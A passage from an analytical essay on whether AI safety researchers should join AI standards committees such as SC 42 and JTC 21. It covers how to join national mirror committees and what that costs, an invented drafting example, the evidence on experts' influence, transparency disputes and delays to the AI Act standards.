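Adan and colleagues saw a similar role for the network that the institutes were about to form. They wrote that it could contribute to formal standards by building agreement on safety practices, although it would not be a standards body itself. They wanted it to start with frontier safety frameworks and leave aside how much risk is acceptable, because that is a decision about values. The 2024 paper on safety institutes, by contrast, gives safety thresholds as its main example of what like-minded institutes could standardise. If neither the institutes nor the committees should decide how much risk the public must accept, the decision falls to legislators and regulators.

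### What the institutes have done since

As of 2024, AI safety institutes had done little standards work, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. A year later, Roberts and Ziosi wrote that the institutes' ties to standards bodies "appear weak". By contrast, MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI had both become liaisons to the ISO/IEC committees, as Cihon had hoped the Partnership would.

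The institutes have made more progress among themselves. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has completed its first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, which builds on a NIST document, tells independent evaluators how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full capabilities and keep proper logs. The network plans to work on evaluating AI agents next. This is the kind of leading-edge work that Roberts and Ziosi wanted the institutes to do. Standards bodies appear in the announcement only as partners in future coordination.

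The network's membership is close to the Seoul model, except that it adds Kenya and includes Germany and Italy only through the EU. China is not a member, so the network can't provide the agreement between the United States and China that the 2024 paper also proposed.

Singapore's government took the lead in a formal body with its proposal to SC 42, but the credit seems to belong to its digital regulator, IMDA, whose earlier testing tools were the basis for the draft. IMDA and EnterpriseSG mention the country's safety institute only as part of a wider national effort. In the United States, NIST (2026) listed among its goals voluntary agreements to test frontier models before release and making the country "a pre-eminent force" in AI standards. These goals don't show what American government experts have contributed to any draft.

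There is little sign that the institutes have become the main advisers to their national bodies, though the public record may miss some activity, since an institute's employee could work on an SC 42 draft without a press release. A researcher who stays out of the committees because she expects her government's institute to cover them should first ask the institute whether it does.

### The opportunity cost

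The strongest reason for a safety researcher not to join a standards committee may be that she has other good uses for her time. She might spend 18 months learning the procedure and then two years on a standard that mostly raises the minimum, when she could have spent that time on work that reaches the leading developers sooner. This argument holds even if committee work is useful, as long as the best alternative is more useful, and there are several candidates.

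A safety researcher could develop evaluations. Like Cihon, a commenter on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* thought that work on measurement has to come before good standards. A company or an institute can use a reliable test for a dangerous capability immediately, and a standards committee can cite it later.

A job at a government institute could give a safety researcher access to unreleased models where developers have agreed to it. It might also be a better route back to the standards committees, since she would return as an adviser with the government's backing.

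A safety researcher could help draft a code for frontier developers, such as the EU's Code of Practice. Or she could work on legislation, through which elected representatives can decide how much risk is acceptable and compel companies to comply, even those that would ignore a voluntary standard.

Nobody has put reliable numbers on either side of this comparison. Cihon himself called measuring the effect of standards engagement "a challenging question". The argument is persuasive for one of the few people who can design a test for deceptive behaviour in a new model, but much less so for a lawyer or an aviation safety engineer who knows risk management well and was never going to do that research.

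### Why the committees still need somebody

Supporters of joining can accept most of this and still argue that work done outside the committees needs people to bring it into them. MLCommons, for example, develops its benchmarks outside ISO, as Roberts and Ziosi recommend, but it also attends SC 42's meetings and is contributing to the draft on benchmarks and red teaming. Two SC 42 standards on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, now cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. MLCommons explains its presence with the saying that "standards are made by those in the room". It is recruiting participants, so it has an incentive to praise the work, but the two standards do cite its benchmarks.

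General standards also need drafters who know the specific problems well enough to notice when a requirement is too weak. A clause that requires "appropriate testing" sounds much like one that requires evaluators to make a serious effort to draw out the model's dangerous capabilities, but only the second stops a company from running a weak test and reporting that it found nothing.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The frameworks often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is, or what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards call for those explanations, but in language too general for frontier AI. The memo recommends that future standards combine the two, and that companies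 decide in advance which decisions an evaluation can lead to, including a halt to development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that the frameworks don't fully match international standards, and that no standardised external audits of them exist.

This work needs a few people who stay, so it doesn't justify sending researchers in large numbers. They couldn't win by numbers anyway. 王 and 曹 reported that China alone has 155 expert registrations in SC 42, covering all of its working groups. Cihon's example of a go-between was Tony Barrett, who brought expertise from the AI safety community to NIST's risk management framework. MLCommons plays a similar part for specialists, who can improve a benchmark in its working groups while its representatives deal with ISO. Researchers can then supply tests without going through the 18 months it takes the go-between to learn how a committee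 works.

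## How to join a committee and what it costs

A researcher who wants to join a committee starts with her own country's standards body. ISO publishes contact details for its members and asks people from countries without a member to write to it directly. The steps are similar everywhere. She finds the mirror committee, gets an organisation's backing, pays any fee, reads drafts, proposes comments, and later asks to be nominated to a working group. The rules on backing and fees vary by country.

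### Britain, Germany and the United States

The British committee, ART/1, mirrors both SC 42 and JTC 21, so one application covers the international and the European work. BSI's public page for the committee, *ART/1*, listed 110 items in progress in June 2026. That is too many for one person to follow closely, so a new member should probably pick one or two projects.

Applicants normally need the support of a nominating organisation, according to BSI's *The benefits of getting involved in developing standards*. Universities, research institutions, charities, professional bodies and trade unions can qualify under BSI's *Nominating Organization Role Description*. The organisation must be formally constituted, speak with authority for an interest that the committee's work affects, and be open to any British interest that shares its objectives. A new safety lab with four staff might struggle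 to meet these conditions, though a university department should have little trouble.

BSI accepts volunteers and contractors as nominees, as well as employees, so an independent researcher can ask a charity or professional body to nominate her. Ordinary companies aren't among the listed categories, but a trade association can nominate their staff. The technology industry's association, techUK (2022), has advertised for members to join ART/1. A nominee who is new to BSI's committees also fills in an application form, and BSI makes the final decision. BSI's *Committee Member Role Description* lists knowledge of standards as desirable but not essential, and mentions no fee.

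DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Artificial intelligence* lists the German mirror committee as NA 043-01-42 GA, which DIN runs jointly with DKE, the national body for electrotechnical standards. Its subgroups handle particular subjects. The one for "foundational standards and conformity", NA 043-01-42-02 AK, is responsible for the European draft on risk management, according to DIN's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026).

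DIN's *1 … 2 … 3 … dabei!* (2025), a brochure for new experts, sets out three formalities:

1. An organisation authorises the expert to take part and to make decisions on its behalf. It can be a company, a research institution, a public authority or a registered association, among others. DIN insists on this because committee decisions can have large economic consequences, and a member who had to keep checking with her employer would hold up the work.
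2. The expert signs over the right to use her contributions. Everyone who drafts a standard is legally a co-author, and without this signature any of them could later block publication.
3. She accepts the confidentiality rules when she first logs in to the document server.

DIN also charges for seats. As of June 2026, an expert paid 1,350 euros for one or two seats, 2,700 for three to five, and up to 16,200 for fifteen or more. Member organisations with up to 2,000 employees get the first two seats for one expert free but pay a membership fee. Experts from the public sector and public research institutions pay nothing if an organisation based in Germany authorises them. This includes university staff, according to Wernicke's presentation of DIN's fee model (*FINA25*, 2024).

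A researcher at a private non-profit should therefore expect to pay, though a single payment of 1,350 euros would cover both the SC 42 mirror committee and the risk management group, since each counts as one seat. According to Wernicke, prospective members can attend as guests without paying until the committee admits them, and nomination to a CEN or ISO working group costs nothing beyond the fee for the seat on the German mirror committee.

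The American mirror committee for SC 42 is INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, run by the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS). Its members are mostly organisations. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* listed the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among them in April 2024, so a group concerned with catastrophic risk can evidently join. A couple of entries on the list are just surnames, which suggests that individuals can too. Prospective members have to ask INCITS about terms, and they should ask about the fee first. The United States doesn't belong to CEN or CENELEC, so joining the American committee gives access to SC 42 but not to JTC 21.

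INCITS is also writing an American standard on frontier risk, the only project among these three countries' committees with that subject in its title. The American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, published on 16 June 2026, invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join. The planned framework covers risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. For an American safety researcher, this looks like a better first project than most of SC 42's programme, because she won't have to persuade anybody that frontier risk is in scope.

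### From reading drafts to leading a project

Most of a new member's work is reading. BSI's committees do much of their business by email and on an online platform. They may meet three or four times a year when they have active projects, and members can attend online. BSI considers a member disengaged if they miss three meetings in a row without sending apologies or comments, but it lets members pause if they give notice.

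People without a seat can also read drafts once they become public. DIN runs a free online portal where anyone can read current drafts and submit comments, which is an easy way to find out whether one enjoys the work. However, drafts become public only after the working group has settled most of the structure, and outsiders aren't present when the committee discusses their comments.

After some time on the mirror committee, a member can ask it to nominate her as an expert to an SC 42 or JTC 21 working group. In Britain, a "UK Expert" generally serves for as long as the project lasts, while a UK Delegate is appointed for a single meeting. At INCITS, all members may attend SC 42's international meetings.

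Editors and project leaders have the most control over a standard's wording. A good time to seek either position is when a new project begins, because under ISO/IEC rules whoever proposes a project also nominates someone to lead it. A researcher who wants the job therefore needs a proposal that her national body will support, and preferably a first draft. Working groups also need convenors to run the meetings, a role that suits someone patient with procedure more than someone who wants to defend a particular clause.

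The people who run these committees give newcomers some consistent advice:

- Bring replacement text. When INCITS revised its own procedures, it asked for "actionable proposed changes for each comment". A comment that only describes a problem leaves somebody else to write the solution, and they may not bother.
- Learn the rules and vocabulary first. DIN recommends starting with the parts of its basic standard, DIN 820, that cover principles and terms. It also gives new experts a free online course.
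- Get involved while the scope is still open. In ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the European Trade Union Confederation and a JTC 21 task group urged civil society organisations to become active nationally while a ballot on a new project was under way. Once members have approved a project, its scope is the first thing to read, since a comment outside it is easy to refuse.
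- Be ready to compromise. BSI lists patience and flexibility as essential qualities in a member, and perseverance as merely desirable.

Perseverance probably belongs higher on that list. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, but DIN's public draft on risk management dates from May 2026. Anyone who joined at the start and left after two years would have missed the enquiry. A newcomer may also need 18 months to learn the process, so a one-year commitment makes little sense unless a colleague is ready to take over.

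### An invented example

The researcher, the draft and all the events in this example are invented. Only the committees and the AI Act are real.

A researcher at a small Berlin non-profit has joined DIN's group for foundational standards and conformity. A draft European standard on risk management reaches the enquiry stage with this clause: "The provider shall test the AI system and shall determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable." She sees a loophole, because a provider could wait for the test results and then choose a limit that its system meets.

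She reads the scope before writing anything. The draft covers high-risk systems under the AI Act, such as medical software, so a comment about biological weapons would go nowhere. But setting limits in advance is good practice for any system, and the law is on her side: Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". She fills in the comment template:

| Clause | Problem | Proposed text |
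|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | The clause does not state when the provider must set the limit for acceptable risk. A provider could set it after seeing the results, so that any result would pass. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires thresholds defined in advance. | Replace with: "Before testing begins, the provider shall document, for each identified risk, the limit above which the risk is unacceptable. The provider shall test the AI system against these limits. If the provider changes a limit after testing begins, it shall record the change and the reason, and shall repeat the affected tests." |

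At the German meeting, an engineer from a medical software company objects that nobody knows a sensible limit for a new kind of system until they have run a few tests. He has a point, because engineers use exploratory tests to find out what to measure. The researcher changes the opening of her proposal to "Before the tests on which it bases its decision", which leaves room for exploration. The engineer accepts this and the group adopts the comment. DIN submits it as Germany's comment, along with the country's vote.

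The comment then goes to JTC 21's working group on operational aspects, in a table with all the others. Another country proposes deleting the clause and leaving the timing to providers. DIN has also nominated the researcher to this working group, so she can answer in person, though here she speaks as an expert and not for Germany. She points to Article 9 and warns that the Commission may refuse to cite a standard that leaves the requirement out, an argument that persuades people who don't much care about frontier risk.

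The group accepts the requirement to set limits in advance but drops the sentence about repeating tests, which several experts consider too expensive. The editor changes the clause and records why the group refused the rest. A provider can still choose a very generous limit, but it must set it before knowing the results, and an auditor can check the date on the document.

The group might have rejected the whole comment. She could then have waited for the standard's next review or asked the German committee to vote against the final text, though it would have been unlikely to do so over one clause. She could have submitted the same comment through DIN's public portal without joining, but the engineer's objection might well have defeated it at the first meeting.

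### Ways in without a seat on a national committee

A researcher who already belongs to a liaison organisation, such as the software security non-profit OWASP, may find it quicker to go through that organisation than to apply to a national body. MLCommons, another liaison, invites newcomers to its working group on AI risk and reliability.

The EU also funds organisations that represent groups with little presence in standards work, such as Small Business Standards, which appoints experts to speak for small companies. It had 71 experts in 2023, including 17 in information and communication technology, and received 88 applications that year, according to Olabarria's *Advancing inclusivity*. The role could suit the founder of a small AI testing company. It's a less natural fit for someone who wants stricter rules whatever they cost, because the experts represent small businesses, which often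 want lighter rules.

ETUC does similar work for trade unions and helps JTC 21's inclusiveness task group publish the newsletter. CEN-CENELEC's *Inclusiveness as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) describes the newsletter as the group's main tool for spreading information about standards work. By February 2025 it went to more than 250 people, according to ETUC, and anyone can ask to receive it.

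StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, offers fellowships to experts who work on standards for digital technology. StandICT.eu's *Expert contribution on Artificial Intelligence at CEN/CENELEC JTC21* describes one fellow's project, which supports the European standards on AI risk management and cybersecurity. It also covers the effects on small businesses and society, so applicants may be asked to explain both. A fellowship helps pay for the work, but the expert still needs a way to join the committee.

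Researchers can contribute without a committee seat through the AI Standards Lab, which Koen Holtman started as a pilot project in March 2023. Its contributors turn AI safety research into text that a standards committee could use, mainly checklists of risk sources, possible harms and countermeasures. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board still listed the Lab as open to remote volunteers in March 2026. People outside Europe can contribute to European drafts this way, but they need someone with a seat to present and defend the text.

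### Hours, pay and travel

The smallest commitment is a few hours a week. *Research Volunteers*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listing that appears to come from the AI Standards Lab, called for 2 to 5 hours a week to review other people's contributions and 5 to 10 hours to write or co-write one. Writers needed basic knowledge of AI and of safety or quality engineering, but didn't have to be experts in the literature. The listing also presented volunteering as a stepping stone to a formal standards body, which seems sensible, since volunteers learn to write in the required style before a committee sees their work.

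Over a year, 2 to 5 hours a week comes to roughly 100 to 260 hours. The time needed for committee membership is harder to estimate because members have little to do for months and then a long draft to read before a deadline. American members may need to set aside more regular time than British ones, as INCITS held monthly online meetings around 2020.

There are a few paid jobs. In late 2023, the AI Standards Lab advertised for two or three full-time research analysts at 25 to 35 US dollars an hour for 8 to 12 months. It wanted strong technical writers with experience in fields such as machine learning or safety engineering, and they didn't have to live in the EU. The Lab was still raising the money to expand at the time. Drafting a standard typically takes longer than these contracts last, so an analyst could easily leave before the committee decided on her text.

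SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, advertised a more lasting position in 2026. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Standards Researcher* describes a full-time job in Paris or London, or remotely for exceptional candidates, with two to six trips a year to standards meetings. The researcher would sit on committees and draft text for ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and NIST.

For most organisations the fee will be a small part of the cost. Five hours of work a week for 48 weeks, at the Lab's 2023 rates, would cost 6,000 to 8,400 dollars, several times what DIN charges for two seats. Anyone who attends international meetings in person also pays for travel, sometimes over long distances. SC 42, for example, held its plenary in Sydney in late 2025. A small organisation can save money by attending online where the committee allows it, and spend its travel budget on the meetings where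 its own comments will be decided.

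## Whether a few experts can change a text

For a researcher about to spend 18 months learning committee procedure, earlier recruits' accounts are encouraging about getting a seat and changing small pieces of wording. But they include no example of an AI developer doing something differently as a result.

An expert's job title on a standards committee is weak evidence that she changed a text, because she can manage a draft for two years and see none of her own ideas survive in it. Changing a text is also weak evidence of making AI safer, because an expert can persuade a working group to adopt her definition without any company noticing.

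### The AI Standards Lab's checklists

Koen Holtman, who sat on JTC 21, started the AI Standards Lab at AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts volunteers into teams for safety research. In a late 2023 post, the lab wrote that its checklists for the AI Act would focus on frontier systems.

Experts can gain influence over a standard by arriving with finished text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting "often starts with an empty page", so whoever already has a policy can "set the frame". He was describing companies that submit their internal policies, but a small group with a good checklist can do the same, especially in a committee that is short of skilled people. At JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of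 technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

According to the same newsletter, the working group set aside earlier contributions to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026 in a separate "Risk Catalogue" project. ETUC didn't name the contributors. The Lab's checklists of risk sources and harms may well have been among the contributions, but that is a guess from the subject matter. A 2026 list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, includes a technical report in preparation called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management".

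If the guess is right, the Lab has partly succeeded, because the committee thought the material was worth a project of its own. But a technical report sets no requirements, so a provider could comply with the risk management standard without reading the checklist, unless the standard refers to it. Detailed material is the easiest thing to postpone when a committee is late, because a long list of hazards gives people plenty to argue about and the Commission is waiting for the main clauses.

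Holtman's most visible contribution may be outside the committee, in the guide by Pouget and colleagues that he helped to update.

### SaferAI and its two drafts

James Gealy, who leads standards work at the non-profit SaferAI, holds two of the more useful roles for a safety organisation. According to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*, he is co-project leader of EN 18228, the European standard on AI risk management. He is also editor of ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, the SC 42 specification on benchmarks and red teaming for advanced language models.

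Gealy spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where his work included training satellite operators and testing and launching the spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station, according to *James Gealy*, a profile on the OECD's AI site. He didn't leave a machine learning laboratory for standards work, and someone with his background gives up fairly little by joining a committee.

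Neither profile credits him with a particular clause, and a project leader doesn't control the text alone. Many other people have worked on EN 18228. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act, and the European Commission reported problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. In June the risk management draft went to an internal committee ballot and attracted a substantial number of comments, including a joint set from trade unions, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. By November the working group was reviewing more than 400 "reconsideration requests". The public draft came out in May 2026 and allowed people outside the committee to comment too.

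No one person can dictate the text under those conditions, but somebody has to propose the wording that settles each dispute, and much of that work falls to the project leaders. A project leader can sometimes influence whether a compromise reads "shall test" or "shall consider testing", and by the three-hundredth request most of the others may accept the wording so they can move on. This is a reason to expect Gealy to have some influence, but it doesn't show how he used it.

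Credit for TS 42119-8 will be even harder to assign, because Singapore's regulator and MLCommons have also contributed to it. If the finished specification has good rules on red teaming, several organisations could reasonably claim credit for them.

SaferAI's representatives also attended the Copenhagen plenary, which had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. They came as members of national delegations, which must present their countries' positions, while groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses took part under their own names.

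### A definition in ten days

Newcomers from outside AI safety have been more specific about what they achieved. Eva Marečková runs a practice that helps small and mid-sized businesses adopt AI. She had never sat on a standards committee before she joined JTC 21's working group on foundational and societal aspects through a StandICT.eu fellowship. Ten days after she got access to the documents, the group's minutes recorded a definition she had proposed, which helped settle open points on a draft standard. Seven weeks after that, the official record of the draft's enquiry included seven formal comments from her.

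This is much faster than the 18 months that one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought a newcomer needs to become comfortable. Both can be right, because a person can offer a useful definition long before she understands the procedure.

Marečková started each comment with an anonymised case from her own practice and ended it with replacement text. She merged her comments with another Czech expert's, and the Czech standards body accepted the set unchanged. A mentor from the fellowship answered her questions about how things are done. A safety researcher could do the same, using incidents and test results in place of client cases.

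She also noticed that the enquiry comments on the logging part came "overwhelmingly from a handful of large member states". She rightly regarded this as a gap in representation, but it may also be an opportunity. A mirror committee in a small country that receives few comments has a reason to welcome a careful one, and the working group has to respond to that comment just as it responds to Germany's.

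Her account appears on the website of the programme that funded her fellowship and ends by inviting others to apply, so it is unlikely to cover disappointments in detail. She doesn't identify the term she defined, and how much a definition matters depends on which clauses use it. She also doesn't report how the working group responded to her seven comments, which it may not have accepted.

Rob van der Veer, who had worked in AI for more than three decades, took a longer route. He first joined JTC 21's cybersecurity group as a representative of the Netherlands. He brought in material from the OWASP AI Exchange, a collection of security guidance he had built with 35 experts from around the world. The text was free of copyright and required no attribution, so a committee could copy whatever it wanted.

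Van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* that this arrangement depended entirely on him, and that OWASP's role "wasn't always taken seriously" because it wasn't an official standards organisation. OWASP applied to become a liaison in January 2024, and the European countries approved the request in a six-week vote. His colleagues could now attend with him or take his place, and he expected the group to stop treating the material as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing".

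Van der Veer has since been elected co-editor of the AI Act security standard, according to *Rob van der Veer*, a profile by his employer, Software Improvement Group. His case is probably the best model for a safety organisation. Dozens of specialists improve a public text, one patient person takes it to the committee, and official status preserves access if that person leaves. But he was soon overstretched. In July 2024 he asked OWASP's board to leave him out of its new project for coordinating standards work because he was already following two sets of drafts and organising 50 experts.

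Even a co-editor has to satisfy the Commission. In late 2025 it reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements needed before the standard could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team then began what ETUC called a comprehensive redrafting. Only people with access to both versions can tell how much of the OWASP material remains.

### Counting the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's study of January 2025 is much less cheerful about who changes the text. Without an official list of members, the Observatory searched online, particularly on LinkedIn, for people who claimed to be involved. It found 143:

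| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The Observatory adds the first two rows together and concludes that more than half of the people it identified represent corporate interests. The 9% for civil society that Euronews reported comes from the same count, so it is a share of the people found through an online search, not of the whole committee.

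The full committee had more than 200 registered experts, according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). If there were exactly 200, including all 143 in the search results, the corporate share would be between 39% and 68%, depending on how many of the other 57 worked for companies or consultancies. The search results may also over-represent consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work.

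The European Commission has given different answers on whether most of JTC 21's experts come from industry. In January 2025 it agreed that industry was still the majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. A year later, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The second statement relies on a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The results are on a platform for committee members, and the Commission didn't say how many people had answered.

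Much of the disagreement may be about how to classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample described themselves as independents, companies' share of the sample would fall from a majority to 38%. Whether that description is fair depends on who pays them, which the committee doesn't require them to declare publicly.

Headcount is not the strongest part of the Observatory's case. Over half of the company representatives were from European firms, and nearly a quarter, about 13 people, were from American ones. Civil society had the same number. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee of 200, too few to dominate it by numbers alone.

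Experts might still change a text by coordinating, though, and the Observatory's interviews with more than ten participants are more informative about this than its count. One anonymous expert recalled hearing much the same opinion from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". In a working group that looks for consensus, this can look like broad agreement. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert defend a comment by a colleague from another country who worked for the same company. The Observatory's sources also suggested that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office.

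These recollections come from a few people, some of them anonymous, but if accurate they are among the best evidence that a small group can change a text. Safety organisations could use the same method openly. SaferAI recruits in both Paris and London, so it could in principle have people on the French and British mirror committees. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardization, has done something similar. Its *Ongoing and past projects* describes a task force of nine experts from eight countries that it set up and trained for JTC 21.

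Groups other than big companies hold some of the important positions. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that is writing the risk management standard, the trade unions lead the inclusiveness group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. However, small businesses may want light rules as much as Microsoft does.

The experts also have heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, according to Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. Smith chairs the AIQI Consortium and knows the process well, so outside campaigners are not the only people who see these problems.

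### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working documents public. These measures would also make it easier to find out whether safety researchers have influenced the standards.

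The European Commission resisted most of this. It replied that it held no record of the experts' employers, since the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person, so it is unclear how the Commission knew in January 2025 that most of them came from industry. It argued that a draft isn't part of EU law until the Commission cites the finished standard, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Applying the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge.

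CEN and CENELEC pointed to their public enquiry and said they had gone beyond their usual practice by offering a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The website and newsletter help outsiders learn what the committee is working on, but they don't show who proposed a particular sentence.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wasn't fully satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had required access to finished harmonised standards but had never decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and participant lists.

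On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

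The headline of the announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), makes the decision sound like more of a defeat for the Commission than it was. The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to act, and the Commission maintains that the internal procedures of CEN and CENELEC are a matter for those organizations. A researcher who joins JTC 21 now will probably work under the existing confidentiality rules for some time.

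### Why influence is hard to measure

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle, since outsiders can read the public draft but not earlier versions. One non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad that they barred even discussing who was on the committee.

The remaining evidence is mostly the accounts participants choose to give. They are usually the only people able to describe their own work, but they have reasons to describe it favorably. Marečková was writing for her funder, and van der Veer was explaining to a board why its new status was valuable. Somebody who attended for a year, lost every argument and went back to research is also unlikely to publish an article about it, so a collection of success stories could be accurate and still overstate a newcomer's chances.

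Making every document public would solve only part of this problem, because nobody can observe the standard the committee would have written without a given expert. When Marečková offered her definition, the group was trying to settle open points in the draft and probably needed wording from someone. Without her it might have chosen a worse definition, or a colleague might have suggested nearly the same one a week later, and the minutes would not show which.

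If EN 18228 turns out to be stricter than ISO/IEC 23894, the older international standard on risk management, the reason could be the work of Gealy and SaferAI, or it could be the requirements of the AI Act. The European standard has to support Article 9 of the Act, and Commission officials have been reviewing drafts and attending meetings throughout. They told the committee that ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't meet the Act's requirements on quality management, partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation. They would have told a committee without safety researchers the same thing.

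Experts could still produce better evidence of their influence than they do now. According to the European Commission, people who contribute text to CEN and CENELEC may keep using their own contributions, provided this doesn't harm the exploitation of the common work. A safety organisation could therefore ask its national body whether it may publish its proposals, with dates, once the draft is public. Readers could then see which proposals the group adopted, weakened or ignored. Much of OWASP's material is already public, so somebody could compare its AI Exchange with the security standard when the standard reaches enquiry. A close match would suggest that the wording came from the AI Exchange, but wouldn't show whether the committee would have found similar wording elsewhere.

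Publishing the failures would be especially useful. If the AI Standards Lab listed every item it submitted and the outcome of each, researchers deciding whether to volunteer would have better evidence than anecdotes.

### From the text to the developer

A researcher who could prove that she wrote a clause would still have to show that it changed a company's behaviour. It is too early to look for such changes from the European standards on risk management and security. In February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. Portail Qualité's 2026 list shows the quality management standard as published but the risk management standard, EN 18228, as still under development, so any company preparing for EN 18228 can work only from the public draft.

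Once the standards are finished, their effect on frontier developers will be easier to check than experts' influence over the drafting, because these developers publish their safety frameworks and date the revisions. If a company started to follow a red-teaming procedure from TS 42119-8 soon after it was published, and cited the specification as its reason, that would be decent evidence of an effect. An auditor's findings from before and after would be better evidence, because a company can change a document without changing what its engineers do.

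A committee can draft from a developer's own policy, so care is needed in judging which text was copied from the other. A developer that complies with a new clause on the first day may have supplied that clause rather than been persuaded to adopt it.

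## Whether standards arrive in time

A clause in a standard cannot change a company's behaviour until the committee finishes the standard, and AI models keep changing in the meantime. JTC 21, which has missed its deadlines, is a good test of how long the wait can be because those deadlines are public.

### Five years to the first citation

JTC 21 first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission published its first draft of the AI Act, so that work could begin before the formal request. The Commission adopted the request on 22 May 2023 and asked for delivery by 30 April 2025, 23 months later. This was optimistic, since a European standard takes six years on average, according to Executive Digest's *UE quer reduzir de seis para quatro anos prazo para criar normas* (2026). The experts also had no final law until July 2024, when nearly 14 of the 23 months had passed.

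As Pouget and colleagues explain, standards bodies usually accept the Commission's requests even when they doubt they can deliver on time, and missing the date has no automatic consequences. They have often struggled with deadlines before, for example on medical devices and radio equipment. For the AI Act, the expected finish kept moving:

| Date of forecast | Source of forecast | Expected finish |
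|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission's request | 30 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | JTC 21's chair | End of 2025 |
| November 2024 | JTC 21's chair | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Partly in 2026 |
| May 2025 | Press reports of an internal timeline | Most standards soon after 2 August 2026, full coverage much later |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC's Technical Boards | Last quarter of 2026 |

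In the 14 months between August 2024 and October 2025, the expected completion date for the standards moved back by about a year. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request to match the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The press had already reported that most of the standards would be ready only in 2026.

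### The October 2025 shortcuts

CEN and CENELEC's Technical Boards met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the work, shortening two stages (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*).

The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already-active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, rather than leaving them to the working groups. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before it went to enquiry. A newcomer could therefore still comment on these drafts but could not join the group writing them.

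CEN and CENELEC also changed the end of the process. If the enquiry vote on a draft is positive, they skip the formal vote and leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Committees could already skip the formal vote in some cases, but here the boards decided in advance to postpone the comments.

The measures make the enquiry much less useful for national comments. A mirror committee may like most of a draft but want one weak clause fixed. If it votes yes, and enough other countries do too, its comment can't affect the first edition, but if it votes no, it may hold up the whole standard over that clause.

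In their announcement, CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental interests, and they mentioned no objections. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint to the Ombudsman came three months before the boards met, so it can't have been about these measures. National bodies can object more effectively by voting against a draft, and they soon rejected one.

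### Where the standards stand

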